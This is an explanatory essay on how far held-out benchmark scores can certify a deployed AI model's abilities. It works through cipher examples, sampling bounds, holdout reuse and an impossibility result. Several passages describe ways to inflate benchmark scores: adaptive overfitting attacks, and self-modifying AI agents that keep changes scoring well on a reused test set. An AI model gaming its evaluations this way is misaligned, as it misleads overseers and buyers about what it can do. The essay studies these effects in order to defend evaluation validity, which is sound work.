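# Whether held-out benchmark tests can certify what a deployed AI model can do

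## What a held-out test measures and what an audit is asked to certify

A held-out test measures how well a machine-learning model performs on items that its developers did not use to train or tune it. It is the standard way to evaluate a model, and developers and researchers use the scores to compare models. An auditor examines a system and reports on it to a regulator, a buyer or the public. The auditor usually has to certify more than the test measured, because people will give the deployed model cases that appeared on no test, and the certification has to cover those cases too.

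### How training works and why developers hold data back

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the model on one example after another, comparing each output with the right answer and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the examples are passages of text, mostly from the Internet, and the right answer is the next word. Many language models then go through a second phase, called instruction tuning in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which brings their responses closer to what people prefer. Refinement after the initial training has since become a main source of improvement, according to the International AI Safety Report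 2026 as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Training can lower a model's error on the training examples in two ways. The model may learn a rule that also fits other examples, or it may in effect store the answers. A score on the training examples does not distinguish between the two, so developers hold back part of their data for testing. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the rule for the rest of the data as, "Anything goes on the training set." The ranking of models depends on the held-out data.

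*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern held-out testing to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Researchers had promised the agency machine translation and computer vision within months or years, and had not come close. In the late 1980s, DARPA began setting narrow problems with public training data and scoring entries on data the entrants had not seen. In MNIST, a well-known later benchmark, models identify handwritten digits in small grey images, and current methods get about 99.87% right. That percentage describes one fixed set of images, but researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average error the model would make on an endless supply of new images from the same source.

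In statistics, a distribution is such a source together with the frequency of each kind of item in it. Items are in-distribution for a model if they come from the same source as its training data, with the same frequencies. They are out-of-distribution if they come from a different source, as photographs of house numbers do for a model trained on MNIST. Randomly splitting one body of data into training and test sets produces an in-distribution test. The boundary is harder to find for language models, because an auditor without access to the training text can only estimate how often a given kind of item occurs in it.

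### A running example: the shift cipher

A shift cipher encodes a message by replacing each letter with the one *k* places later in the alphabet, starting again at *a* after *z*. Its short name is rot-*k*, for "rotate by *k*". The best known is rot-13, which members of online puzzle forums use to post hints that nobody will read by accident.

To encode a word, we number the letters from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*, add *k* to each number, and subtract 26 from any result above 25. In symbols, a letter with number *p* becomes the letter with number (*p* + *k*) mod 26. The word "stay" is encoded as follows.

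| | s | t | a | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the letter | 18 | 19 | 0 | 24 |
| Add 13 | 31 → 5 | 32 → 6 | 13 | 37 → 11 |
| In rot-13 | f | g | n | l |
| Add 2 | 20 | 21 | 2 | 26 → 0 |
| In rot-2 | u | v | c | a |

To decode a message, we subtract the shift from each letter and add 26 to any negative result. Subtracting 13 from each letter of "fgnl", or 2 from each letter of "uvca", gives "stay". Only the value of *k* changes, and the procedure works equally well for any words and for all 25 shifts that alter a message. So, as McCoy and colleagues remark, if a person deciphered one message in rot-13, we might assume that they knew the procedure and could manage any other shift.

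That assumption draws on what we know about people, and it may not hold for a model whose skill comes from examples. The same researchers found that the language model GPT-4 did much better on rot-13 than on rot-2. One possible explanation is that the training text contains more examples of rot-13, which they estimate is about 60 times as common as rot-2 in Internet text.

Suppose a tester mixes the two ciphers in that proportion, so that 60 of every 61 messages are in rot-13. A model that decoded every rot-13 message and no rot-2 message would score 98%. The score would be accurate and the test would be in-distribution for these two ciphers, but the model would be useless to a user who needed rot-2.

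### Task families and capability envelopes

Whether 98% is a good result here depends on the claim it is meant to support. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) make the claim explicit by tying every capability to a task family, the full set of tasks that the claim covers. They define a task as a distribution from which the tester draws items, together with a rule for judging the answers. For addition, each pair of numbers is a separate task, and the family contains all the pairs. For the cipher, the family might be "decode an English message under any shift from 1 to 25". Rot-2 and rot-13 are then task variants, versions of a task that need the same procedure but differ in a setting.

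The results for a family of tasks can be summarized in more than one way. For Wu and colleagues, a capability is either the full list of error rates, one for each task, or the worst rate in the family. Many published scores are averages instead. The model in the example has an average accuracy of 98% on the tester's mix and a worst-case accuracy of zero.

The capability envelope of a model is the range of tasks and conditions over which it performs to a stated standard. For the same model, with a standard of 95% correct, rot-13 is inside the envelope and rot-2 is outside it. "Capability envelope" is not a standard term, and writers on AI use several similar ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses "operational envelope", which covers the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools and any hostile conditions. *Prediction certification cannot replace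 explanation certification* (2026) uses the narrower "competence envelope", which covers only the conditions under which a system's predictions are reliable and the accompanying explanations are faithful.

The closest established concept is the operational design domain in automated driving, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this wording from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The conditions may include weather, place, time of day and type of road. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes using operational design domains for AI in general, and gives the example that a system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm.

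As NIST, the US standards institute, points out, manufacturers use the operational design domain to express their design intent. A capability envelope, however, has to be found by measuring performance. A developer can declare that a product decodes all 25 shifts even if its envelope contains only one of them. Much of an audit consists of checking whether the declared domain lies inside the envelope.

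*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that a weaker system whose failures can be predicted from features of the task is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. An organization can keep the weaker system away from the tasks it fails. For example, if users knew that a model could decode only rot-13, they could send other messages elsewhere.

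### Claims of competence and claims of inability

Auditors encounter two kinds of claim about what a model can do. A competence claim is that the model performs to a stated standard across a task family. An inability claim is that the model cannot do a given thing, usually something dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments that check whether a model has any of a list of abilities fixed in advance. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames the question as what a model could enable a particular actor to accomplish. The answers can be used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that these arguments often rely on a model's failure to demonstrate some ability.

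A claim about how a model performed on a test needs different evidence from a claim about what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A poor result may therefore reflect a poor attempt rather than a lack of capability. In their cipher tests, McCoy and colleagues simply asked for the answer. They conclude that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but decline to conclude that the models cannot do them. That stronger claim would be true only if the models failed under every way of prompting, including requests to work step by step.

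To support an inability claim, a tester has to try everything a determined user might try, and a single reliable method that works refutes the claim. For a competence claim, the tester should use the model as its ordinary users will. One failure does not refute the claim unless the standard is perfection, and one clever prompt that succeeds does little to support it. Competence claims are the main concern from here on.

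### Three steps from a score to a certificate

An auditor who signs a certificate states that a claim holds for a named task family, with a stated error and a stated confidence. An example would be: "For every shift from 1 to 25, the measured accuracy is within two percentage points of this system's true accuracy, with 95% confidence." Wu and colleagues give the general form. Let *C* be the true value of the capability over the whole family and *Ĉ* the estimate from the test. The evaluation succeeds if

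Pr(|*Ĉ* − *C*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every model that the auditor might face, where ε is the permitted error and 1 − δ the confidence. (In the example ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, and *C* is a list of 25 accuracies, all of which must be within the margin at once.) Their analysis assumes that the evaluator knows the complete task family. They note that in practice the evaluator may know only part of it, and for a general-purpose assistant it is hard to see how anyone could write the whole family down.

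Between the score and such a certificate lie three steps of inference, each with its own assumptions.

Suppose a model decodes 96 of 100 rot-13 messages, and the auditor infers that it will decode about 96% of further messages of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this inference "generalization" and list three conditions that together suffice for it. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent random draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. None of these conditions concerns how the model works inside, so the method works equally well for a small digit classifier and a large language model.

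**From similar items to new variants.** Here the auditor generalizes from rot-13 to rot-2, or to any other shift that the test left out. Testing more rot-13 messages does not help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. Up to that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the first emerald examined afterward. Similarly, a perfect score on a test of common words in rot-13 fits "decodes shift ciphers", "decodes rot-13" and "decodes rot-13 when the words are common", but only the first description implies that the model can decode rot-2.

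Another kind of evidence could decide between them, such as a test that deliberately varies the shift, or knowledge of how the model arrives at its answers. Capability profiles, which the paper on workplace tasks recommends, are an attempt to supply such evidence. Testers estimate a system's underlying abilities, compare them with what a new task demands, and predict the result. The prediction is only as good as the assumption that an ability measured on some tasks carries over to others that make the same demands. Rot-13 and rot-2 make the same demands on anyone who uses the procedure, but they may not for a model that reaches its answers some other way.

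**From the tested model to the deployed system.** The system people use is rarely the one that was tested. A company may connect the model to a database, give it instructions and tools, and have an employee check the output. Reynolds proposes describing both the test and the use with the same five entries (the object tested or used, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period) and comparing the two descriptions entry by entry.

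Reynolds's invented legal example shows what can go wrong when a test measures something different from what an audit is asked to certify. A model answers 90% of held-out legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a research tool. But the tool overlooks a decisive precedent in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. One in five final memos is therefore defective, even though both figures are accurate. Neither study counted missed precedents, because the test never required the model to search and the lawyers were looking only for false citations.

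Test results can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim requires a definition of failure, a specified envelope and documented evidence from the exact configuration in use. If somebody changes the prompt, the model or a tool, the affected parts need a new test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) similarly argues that test results for foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products, do not predict what will happen after a modification.

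An auditor can sometimes test the deployed system directly instead of relying on a benchmark. A law firm, for example, could sample its own requests, run them through the complete system and have experts grade the finished memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of building on it. The study is often better evidence for that firm than a benchmark, but it supports a narrower claim, about one workflow and the kinds of request the firm sampled. The auditor would still need to justify extending the results to unfamiliar requests.

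The argument fails if any one step fails, and the legal example shows that it can fail even when each step has support separately. The evidence therefore has to show under what conditions a model's good performance on held-out items allows an auditor to certify that the deployed system will also do well on variants nobody tested.

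## What a random sample of test items guarantees

When an auditor draws test items at random from a source, the score supports a guarantee about the model's performance on the rest of that source. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, a property of held-out testing that Wu and colleagues call crucial but often overlooked. This property is the strongest argument for the method, since an auditor rarely knows how a large language model arrives at its answers.

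The rot-13 messages that the source could produce are like balls in an urn. A ball is red if the model would decode that message wrongly, and white otherwise. The model's workings determine which balls are red but don't affect which ones the auditor draws. If 1% of the balls are red, each draw has a 1% chance of being red, whether the red balls stand for long messages, messages with rare words, or messages with nothing in common.

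### How many messages a claim requires

Suppose the model's true error rate is *p*. The chance that it decodes *n* independent random messages without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299 this is just under 5%. A model with an error rate above 1% would therefore get through 299 messages without a failure less than one time in twenty. If the auditor sees no failure, the error rate on such messages is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. (The confidence describes the method, which passes a model this bad at most 5% of the time. It is not a 95% probability that this particular model is good.)

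Nothing follows about rot-2, because a clean record on rot-13 does not show whether the model has learned the general procedure.

Testing every shift gives only weak evidence about each one. If the auditor spreads 300 messages evenly over the 25 shifts, each shift gets 12, and a model that fails 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of handling all 12 correctly. So even if the model handles all 300 correctly, the test limits the error rate on each shift only to about 22%. The test also limits the average error rate over the 25 shifts to about 1%, but this doesn't rule out a 22% error rate on a single shift, which would add less than one percentage point to the average.

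To set a limit of 1% on all 25 shifts at once, the auditor must allow for 25 chances of being misled. The usual tool is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the auditor allows a 0.2% chance of being misled on each shift, the total chance is at most 5%. This takes 619 clean messages per shift, or 15,475 in all. The auditor can then report a limit for each clean shift, even if the model fails on others.

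An all-or-nothing certificate requires fewer test messages. The auditor signs only if no shift produces any failure, so a certificate can be false only if the bad shift produces no failures during testing. Testing 299 messages per shift keeps the chance of that below 5%.

Both calculations assume that the test found no failures. When there are failures, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that a measured accuracy is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²*n*). Under this bound, the earlier example certificate, in which all 25 measured accuracies lie within two percentage points of the true values, requires 8,635 messages per shift.

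| Claim, at 95% confidence | Messages per shift | Messages in all |
|---|---|---|
| Error at most 1% on rot-13, after no failures | 299 | 299 |
| Error at most 22% on each of 25 shifts, after no failures | 12 | 300 |
| Error at most 1% on all 25 shifts, signed only if there are no failures at all | 299 | 7,475 |
| A separate 1% limit for each clean shift, with the whole list correct | 619 | 15,475 |
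| All 25 measured accuracies within two points of the truth | 8,635 | 215,875 |

A computer can easily generate and mark 200,000 cipher messages, but a test that large would be impractical for legal questions that an expert has to write and grade.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Most evaluators reuse a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, rather than drawing new ones, and report the percentage of correct answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that this percentage might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy across the wider population of questions they represent.

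The estimates are usually similar but differ in their uncertainty. Two hypothetical models each score 80% on 200 questions. Model A always answers the same 160 correctly and the other 40 incorrectly. Model B has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. For both models, the textbook 95% interval, which treats the 200 results as a random sample, extends about 5.5 percentage points either side of the score.

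That interval is much too wide for model A's benchmark accuracy, because another run would give exactly 80% again. It is right for the model's generalized accuracy, because a different 200 questions might have included more of the kind it fails. Ten runs over the same questions would not narrow that interval. For model B, ten runs would shrink both intervals to about 1.8 points, because the only uncertainty came from the model's inconsistent answers.

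Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows both kinds for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chooses the higher-scoring model may then get one that scored higher only because the selection of questions happened to favor it.

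Keller and colleagues also try a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance π that a language model answers a question correctly satisfies

log(π / (1 − π)) = *a* − *d*,

where *a* is the ability of the language model and *d* the difficulty of the question. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution and estimates everything together. The researchers applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

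The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions about item difficulty. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow, although the method offers some ways of checking.

For an auditor, the by-products may be more useful than the precision. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models, so an auditor cannot rely on those labels to find the hard cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, their results were more consistent on any one question and differed more from question to question. Their errors on that task therefore look more like those of model A, and an auditor has a better chance of learning which questions to keep away from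 the system.

Generalized accuracy still refers to questions "similar to those in the benchmark", so if every benchmark question is in rot-13, every question in the wider population is too. According to the textbook chapter *Validity*, more items and better estimators reduce the error on the benchmark's own distribution, but do not establish that the result carries over to other wordings, other formats or deployment. Benchmark authors also seldom draw their questions at random from a defined population, so the "wider population" may be a convenient assumption. In the cipher example, by contrast, the auditor can draw from that population.

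### Testing several environments with one sample

A deployed model often serves several groups of users or handles several kinds of request, and an auditor may want its error rate for each. Wu and colleagues call each group or kind of request an environment and treat it as a distribution over items. Estimating the error rates in *m* environments to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, takes on the order of *m*·log(*m*/δ)/ε² items if each environment is sampled separately. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, because any method needs at least on the order of *m*/ε² items. Their proof uses a model whose error rate in each environment depends on a separate coin toss, so results from one environment give no information about another.

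When environments share items, one sample can serve several of them. The method has four steps.

1. The auditor chooses a single distribution *q* that covers the items of every environment, draws all the test items from it and records each result as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
2. To estimate the error in environment *i*, the auditor multiplies the result on each item *z* by the weight *p*ᵢ(*z*)/*q*(*z*), which is large for items that are more common in that environment than in the sample. On average, the weighted results equal the true error rate.
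3. Large weights make the estimate unstable, because a few items count for a great deal. To limit the damage, the auditor splits the sample into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages.
4. A union bound over the *m* environments makes all the estimates hold together.

The cost depends on how large the weights have to be. The chi-squared divergence measures this for one environment:

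χ²(*p*ᵢ‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*z*)²/*q*(*z*) − 1, summed over all items *z*.

It is zero if *p*ᵢ and *q* are identical and grows as *q* neglects items that *p*ᵢ needs. For any choice of *q*, some environment has the largest divergence. The chi-squared radius *V* is the smallest value to which a good choice of *q* can reduce that largest divergence. The theorem states that a sample of order

*n* = (1 + *V*)·log(*m*/δ)/ε²

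is enough to estimate the error in all *m* environments to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order *V*/ε², under a condition on how thinly the sample may cover any one environment.

Overlap between groups can greatly reduce the number of test items needed. Suppose 25 groups of customers each draw their requests evenly from half of a common pool, with a different half for each group. If *q* is uniform over the pool, every weight is either 2 or 0, and 1 + *V* is at most 2. The formula then requires less than a tenth of the items that separate sampling would take. It still includes the logarithm, which Wu and colleagues show is unavoidable even when *V* is small.

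The 25 shifts are the opposite case, because each test item is a message together with its shift, so no item belongs to two shifts. Suppose *q* devotes a share *a*ₖ of the sample to shift *k*. The sum Σ *p*ₖ²/*q* is smallest when *q* follows the shift's own distribution within that share, so that *q* = *a*ₖ*p*ₖ on those items, and the sum is then 1/*a*ₖ. The 25 shares add up to 1, so at least one is 1/25 or smaller, and for that shift the sum is at least 25. Equal shares give exactly 25 for every shift. Hence 1 + *V* = 25, and the formula gives the same number of test items as testing each shift separately.

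The radius measures overlap between items and takes no account of any procedure they have in common. To a person, rot-2 and rot-13 are almost the same task, but in this calculation they are as unrelated as rot-2 and contract law. To let results on one shift count as evidence about another, an auditor would need an assumption about the model, and the theorem makes none. It also covers only the environments on the auditor's list, and only average error in each. (For claims that a model is correct on every item, the same paper proves that finite testing cannot in general be enough.)

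### When deployment differs from the test

Users may send a mix of messages that appears on no list. If the mix is close to the tested one, the auditor can still say something. The total-variation distance between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of items:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|, taken over all sets *A*.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no items in common. Now let *A* be the set of items on which a particular model fails. Its error rate is *P*(*A*) in the test and *Q*(*A*) in deployment, and the two cannot differ by more than the distance. So, for any model,

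error under *Q* ≤ error under *P* + TV(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose the auditor has shown that the model's error rate on rot-13 is at most 1%, and 5% of the messages in deployment use other shifts. The distance between the test and deployment distributions is then 0.05, so the error rate in deployment is at most 6%, even if the model fails on every new message. If all the messages in deployment are in rot-2, the distance is 1 and the bound is 101%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

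A slight overlap helps little more than none. In the earlier example, one message in 61 was in rot-2 and the rest were in rot-13. A model with a 1% error rate on that mix could still fail on 61% of the rot-2 messages, because they make up so little of the total. The total-variation bound is even weaker, allowing failure on over 99% of them.

Wu and colleagues use the same inequality to cover infinitely many environments with a finite test. The auditor picks a finite set of reference distributions such that every environment lies within ε/2 of one of them, and estimates the error on each reference to within ε/2. The two errors add up to at most ε. This works when the environments form a family that varies smoothly, such as strings of *k* coin tosses with any bias. For that family, a sample of order √*k*·log(*k*/εδ)/ε² is enough. The shifts of a cipher do not vary smoothly in this sense, because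 rot-2 is as far from rot-3 as it is from rot-13.

### A bound that uses the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, offer a similar inequality as the theoretical basis for their view that language models reason well only on problems like those in their training data. For a loss between 0 and *B*, with *n* training examples, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

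test error ≤ average training error + 2*B*·TV(training, test) + *B*·√(log(1/δ)/2*n*).

The middle term is the total-variation bound. Its factor of 2 is unnecessary for losses in this range, but harmless. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The proof applies this inequality to the model's losses on its own training examples, treating them as independent draws whose average is the true error. That assumption is false because training chose the model's parameters to make those losses small.

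The problem shows up in a model that stores the answers to 10,000 training messages and outputs nonsense for any other. Its average training error is zero. If the test messages come from the same source as the training messages, the total-variation term is also zero. Applied to this training error with δ = 5%, the theorem would limit the true error to about 1.2%. But if the source can produce vastly more than 10,000 messages, the true error is close to 100%.

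The theorem is false as stated, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that was final before anyone drew the sample. The simplest fix is to replace the training error with the error on a held-out sample, which gives the inequality of the previous section. The alternative is to allow for every model that training might have produced, as classical learning theory does, but that requires a sample large enough to cover the whole class of possible models.

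Even after the repair, the inequality gives limited support to Zhao and colleagues' view. It is an upper limit on error, so a large distance between training and test data allows for failure but does not predict it. A model that had learned to subtract any shift would make no errors on rot-2, even though rot-2 is at a total-variation distance of 1 from its training data. Experiments are needed to show whether models fail in such cases. Zhao and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained models on letter-shifting tasks, do not depend on the theorem.

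### Using the same held-out set again and again

Training examples shape a model directly, and a held-out set can shape it indirectly if developers keep consulting its scores. This can happen even if they use the scores only to choose among versions. Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of a prompt, each with a true error rate of 1.5%, and tests them all on the same 299 messages. Each version has about a 1% chance of making no errors. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about two in three, and the developer could present that result as proof of an error rate below 1%.

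Statisticians can correct for this when the candidates are all fixed in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the chance that any of *k* scores on *n* test items is off by more than ε is then at most 2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*). The number of items needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For accuracy within two points at 95% confidence, one model needs 4,612 items and a thousand models need 13,246.

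The correction fails once developers use earlier scores to design new candidates, because each new candidate then depends on the test items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with pure noise. An imaginary analyst received 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The analyst kept the attributes that showed some correlation with the label in both sets, chose the 500 strongest in the training set and combined them by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but only 50% on fresh data. Because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, chance correlations in that set inflated the score.

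Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no data except the scores. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score better than chance and submits their majority vote. Each kept set was slightly lucky on those particular items, and the vote combines that luck. After *k* submissions on a test of *n* items, the score exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*), although the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

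Both groups propose remedies that limit how much each score reveals. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, controls the developer's access to the held-out set. For each query, it compares the training and held-out averages. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns only the training average. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with some noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries.

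The noise makes the answers nearly insensitive to any single held-out item, a property called differential privacy. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, had linked this property to valid statistics. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a suitable sample, all the answers are accurate at the same time, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set.

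Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for public competitions such as those on Kaggle. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the number of such improvements is limited, and so is the number of possible feedback histories. A union bound over these histories restores the guarantee. The error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions. However, participants get an accurate score only for the best model so far. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, because there had been little overfitting to correct.

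That mild result seems typical of single-score competitions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting from reuse. A possible explanation from Blum and Hardt is that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

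However, language-model benchmarks now often report results on many tasks, and a model can be the best under one weighting of the tasks but not another. Allouah and Duchi prove that having multiple criteria quickly weakens the protection. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the necessary size grows with √*k*.

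They also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. The attacker wrote random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final entry ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and the researchers leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

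Automated development makes large numbers of submissions more likely. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed test set. With their method, REUSE, the agent learns only whether a change was accepted, and the permitted error is divided among all possible sequences of decisions. In trials of 200 rounds on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements. With REUSE the figure was 0%, and the final systems performed almost as well as the best of the others.

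The protection makes small improvements harder to detect as the search goes on. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, each round has eight candidates, and a new version disagrees with the old one on 5% of the items. By the formula of Sun and colleagues, the method can reliably detect an improvement of about 0.8 percentage points in the first round. By round 200, after ten accepted changes, an improvement has to be about 2.8 points to be reliably detected.

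An outside auditor can usually take a simpler approach and draw new items after the model is final. For ciphers, this takes almost no effort. When experts have to write each question, the auditor may have to reuse an old set, and would then need to know how often the developer had consulted it and what the developer had seen.

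## Why no finite test can certify every case, and which assumptions help

Testing a model on a random sample can bound its average error, but some claims allow no errors. "This model adds any two whole numbers correctly" is false if the model gets a single pair wrong, and "this model decodes every eight-letter message" is false if it garbles one. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing alone cannot in general establish such claims. In black-box testing, the tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not how the model produces them.

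### A model with a hidden block of failures

Suppose that a model's inputs are strings of *n* bits, so that there are 2^*n* of them, and a tester wants to know how many the model gets wrong. The tester may make *T* queries and may choose each one in the light of earlier results. Theorem 3.10 of the paper states that if

*T*·(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*n* − 2),

then no testing method can be relied on, for every model, to estimate the number of failing inputs to within *M*. "Relied on" here means succeeding at least two times in three.

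The proof compares a model that is always right with one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs and is right everywhere else. A coin toss decides which model the tester gets.

1. Against the flawless model, every answer is right, so a tester with a fixed method always makes the same *T* queries. Against the other model, the tester makes those same queries until one of them lands in the block. Choosing queries adaptively does not help, because until then there is nothing to react to.
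2. Each query has a chance of about (2*M* + 1)/2^*n* of landing in the block. By the condition in the theorem, the chance that any of the *T* queries does so is at most about one in four.
3. In the other three-quarters of cases, the tester sees exactly the same results from both models and has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of *M* or less is off by more than *M* for the model with the block. A higher estimate is off by more than *M* for the flawless one.
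4. A low estimate is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and a high one with probability at least 1/2. Both exceed one in three.

A tester who picks queries at random is in effect choosing among fixed methods by lottery, so the same limit applies.

The theorem holds even when the models are restricted to simple ones, namely Boolean circuits (networks of elementary logic gates) of limited size. The faulty model needs only two comparisons to check whether the input lies within the block, endpoints included, and the number of gates required grows in proportion to *n*. The result holds even if the tester makes more queries than it would take to write down the whole circuit. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, but have not proved it.

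Suppose each input is 40 bits long, about the size of an eight-letter message at five bits per letter. There are then about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. With a million queries, the block can contain up to 274,877 failing inputs. Even if every answer is correct, the tester cannot reliably estimate the number of failures to within about 137,000. Establishing that there are no failures is harder still. The theorem rules it out even with 275 billion queries, a quarter of all the inputs. Trying all 1.1 trillion inputs at a thousand per second would take about 35 years, and every extra letter would multiply the time by 32.

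### Why this does not contradict the sampling guarantees

A block of 274,877 inputs is only one in four million of the possible inputs. A million random messages without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about three in a million. The faulty model's error rate is well below that limit. The sample therefore gives a correct limit on the share of inputs that fail, but by the theorem, the tester still doesn't know how many fail.

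In the proof, the error rate that can go undetected is at most about 1/(4*T*). Longer inputs allow more failures but don't raise this limit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same limit for sampling. If an output's probability is far below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* will almost always miss it, so the sample cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

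Whether one failure in four million matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If users send messages at random, a service that handles a billion messages a day would get about 250 of them wrong. An attacker who knew where the block was could make the model fail every time.

A "certificate" in the research literature may not cover every case. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* offers "formal" certificates for leading language models, but these are high-confidence bounds on the probability of a correct answer to a prompt drawn from a specified distribution, so they describe average error. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) points out that, for software in general, only an exhaustive sample could justify concluding that some behavior never occurs, and black-box testing cannot show that a sample is exhaustive.

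### When a few tests are enough

The theorem assumes that the tester cannot rule out a model that is right almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the tester can rule this out. A parity function looks at certain positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester knows that the model computes some parity function, but not whether it looks at the right positions.

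If the model computes parity over the wrong bit positions, at least one position affects the model's output but not the correct output, or the reverse. Flipping that bit changes only one of the two outputs, so it turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. The inputs therefore form pairs with exactly one error in each, and the model errs on exactly half of all inputs. Its chance of passing 20 random tests is about one in a million.

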